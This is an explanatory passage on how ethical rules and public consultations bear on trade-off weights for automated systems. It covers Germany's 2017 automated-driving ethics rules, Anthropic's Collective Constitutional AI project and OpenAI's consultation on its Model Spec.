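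In 2017, an ethics commission on automated driving appointed by Germany's federal transport ministry published 20 rules. When an accident is unavoidable, the ninth rule forbids any distinction between potential victims based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, although under the rule general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. A 2021 German law likewise bars autonomous vehicles from weighing people's personal characteristics when danger to someone's life is unavoidable.

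The German rule conflicts with the strong preference for sparing the young on the Moral Machine. A designer who follows it must give age zero weight, whatever the survey finds. The rule reflects the view that every person has equal dignity. Another ethical filter might be less strict, since someone who counts the years of life a victim stands to lose could defend at least some preference for the young. Public judgments can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about whether those judgments should count.

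The rule gives much less guidance on violations by the vehicle. It doesn't forbid a designer from weighing a traffic offence against an injury, but it includes no suggested penalty, so a German ambulance service would still need another source for its exchange rate between the two.

### What public consultations have produced

AI companies have also asked the public how their systems should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran a project called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 American adults, chosen to reflect the population in age, gender, income and region, used the online platform Polis to vote on short statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

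The organizers turned statements with broad support across different groups of participants into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own list. Anthropic then trained one model on each list. The two performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias. Anthropic later added a principle about disability rights from the public list to the constitution for its commercial Claude 3 models.

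In August 2025, OpenAI reported the results of its consultation on the Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people from around the world had ranked different model responses to the same prompts and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared these rankings with those a model produced when it followed the Model Spec, and the two mostly agreed. Where they didn't, OpenAI considered changes to the document, adopted some and postponed or rejected others. Participants could therefore influence the wording, but the company decided which of their objections to act on.

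Neither project produced a numerical trade-off weight. Collective Constitutional AI recorded how many people supported each statement. If 90% agree that an AI should be honest and 80% agree that it should avoid causing distress, we still can't tell how much distress would justify a lie. The training method can also introduce weights that the participants never voted on. In Constitutional AI as Anthropic first described it, a model judges each pair of responses by a principle drawn at random from the list, so two principles on the same theme give that theme about twice the influence that one would.

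OpenAI came closer, because its participants ranked responses. An analyst could break those rankings into pairwise comparisons and fit weights to them, if the responses varied in the right ways. OpenAI used the rankings to find disagreements and revise its text. An ambulance service that consulted residents in the same way might learn that they want drivers to obey traffic law except in a serious emergency, but the engineer would still have to decide how many minutes saved would justify breaking it.
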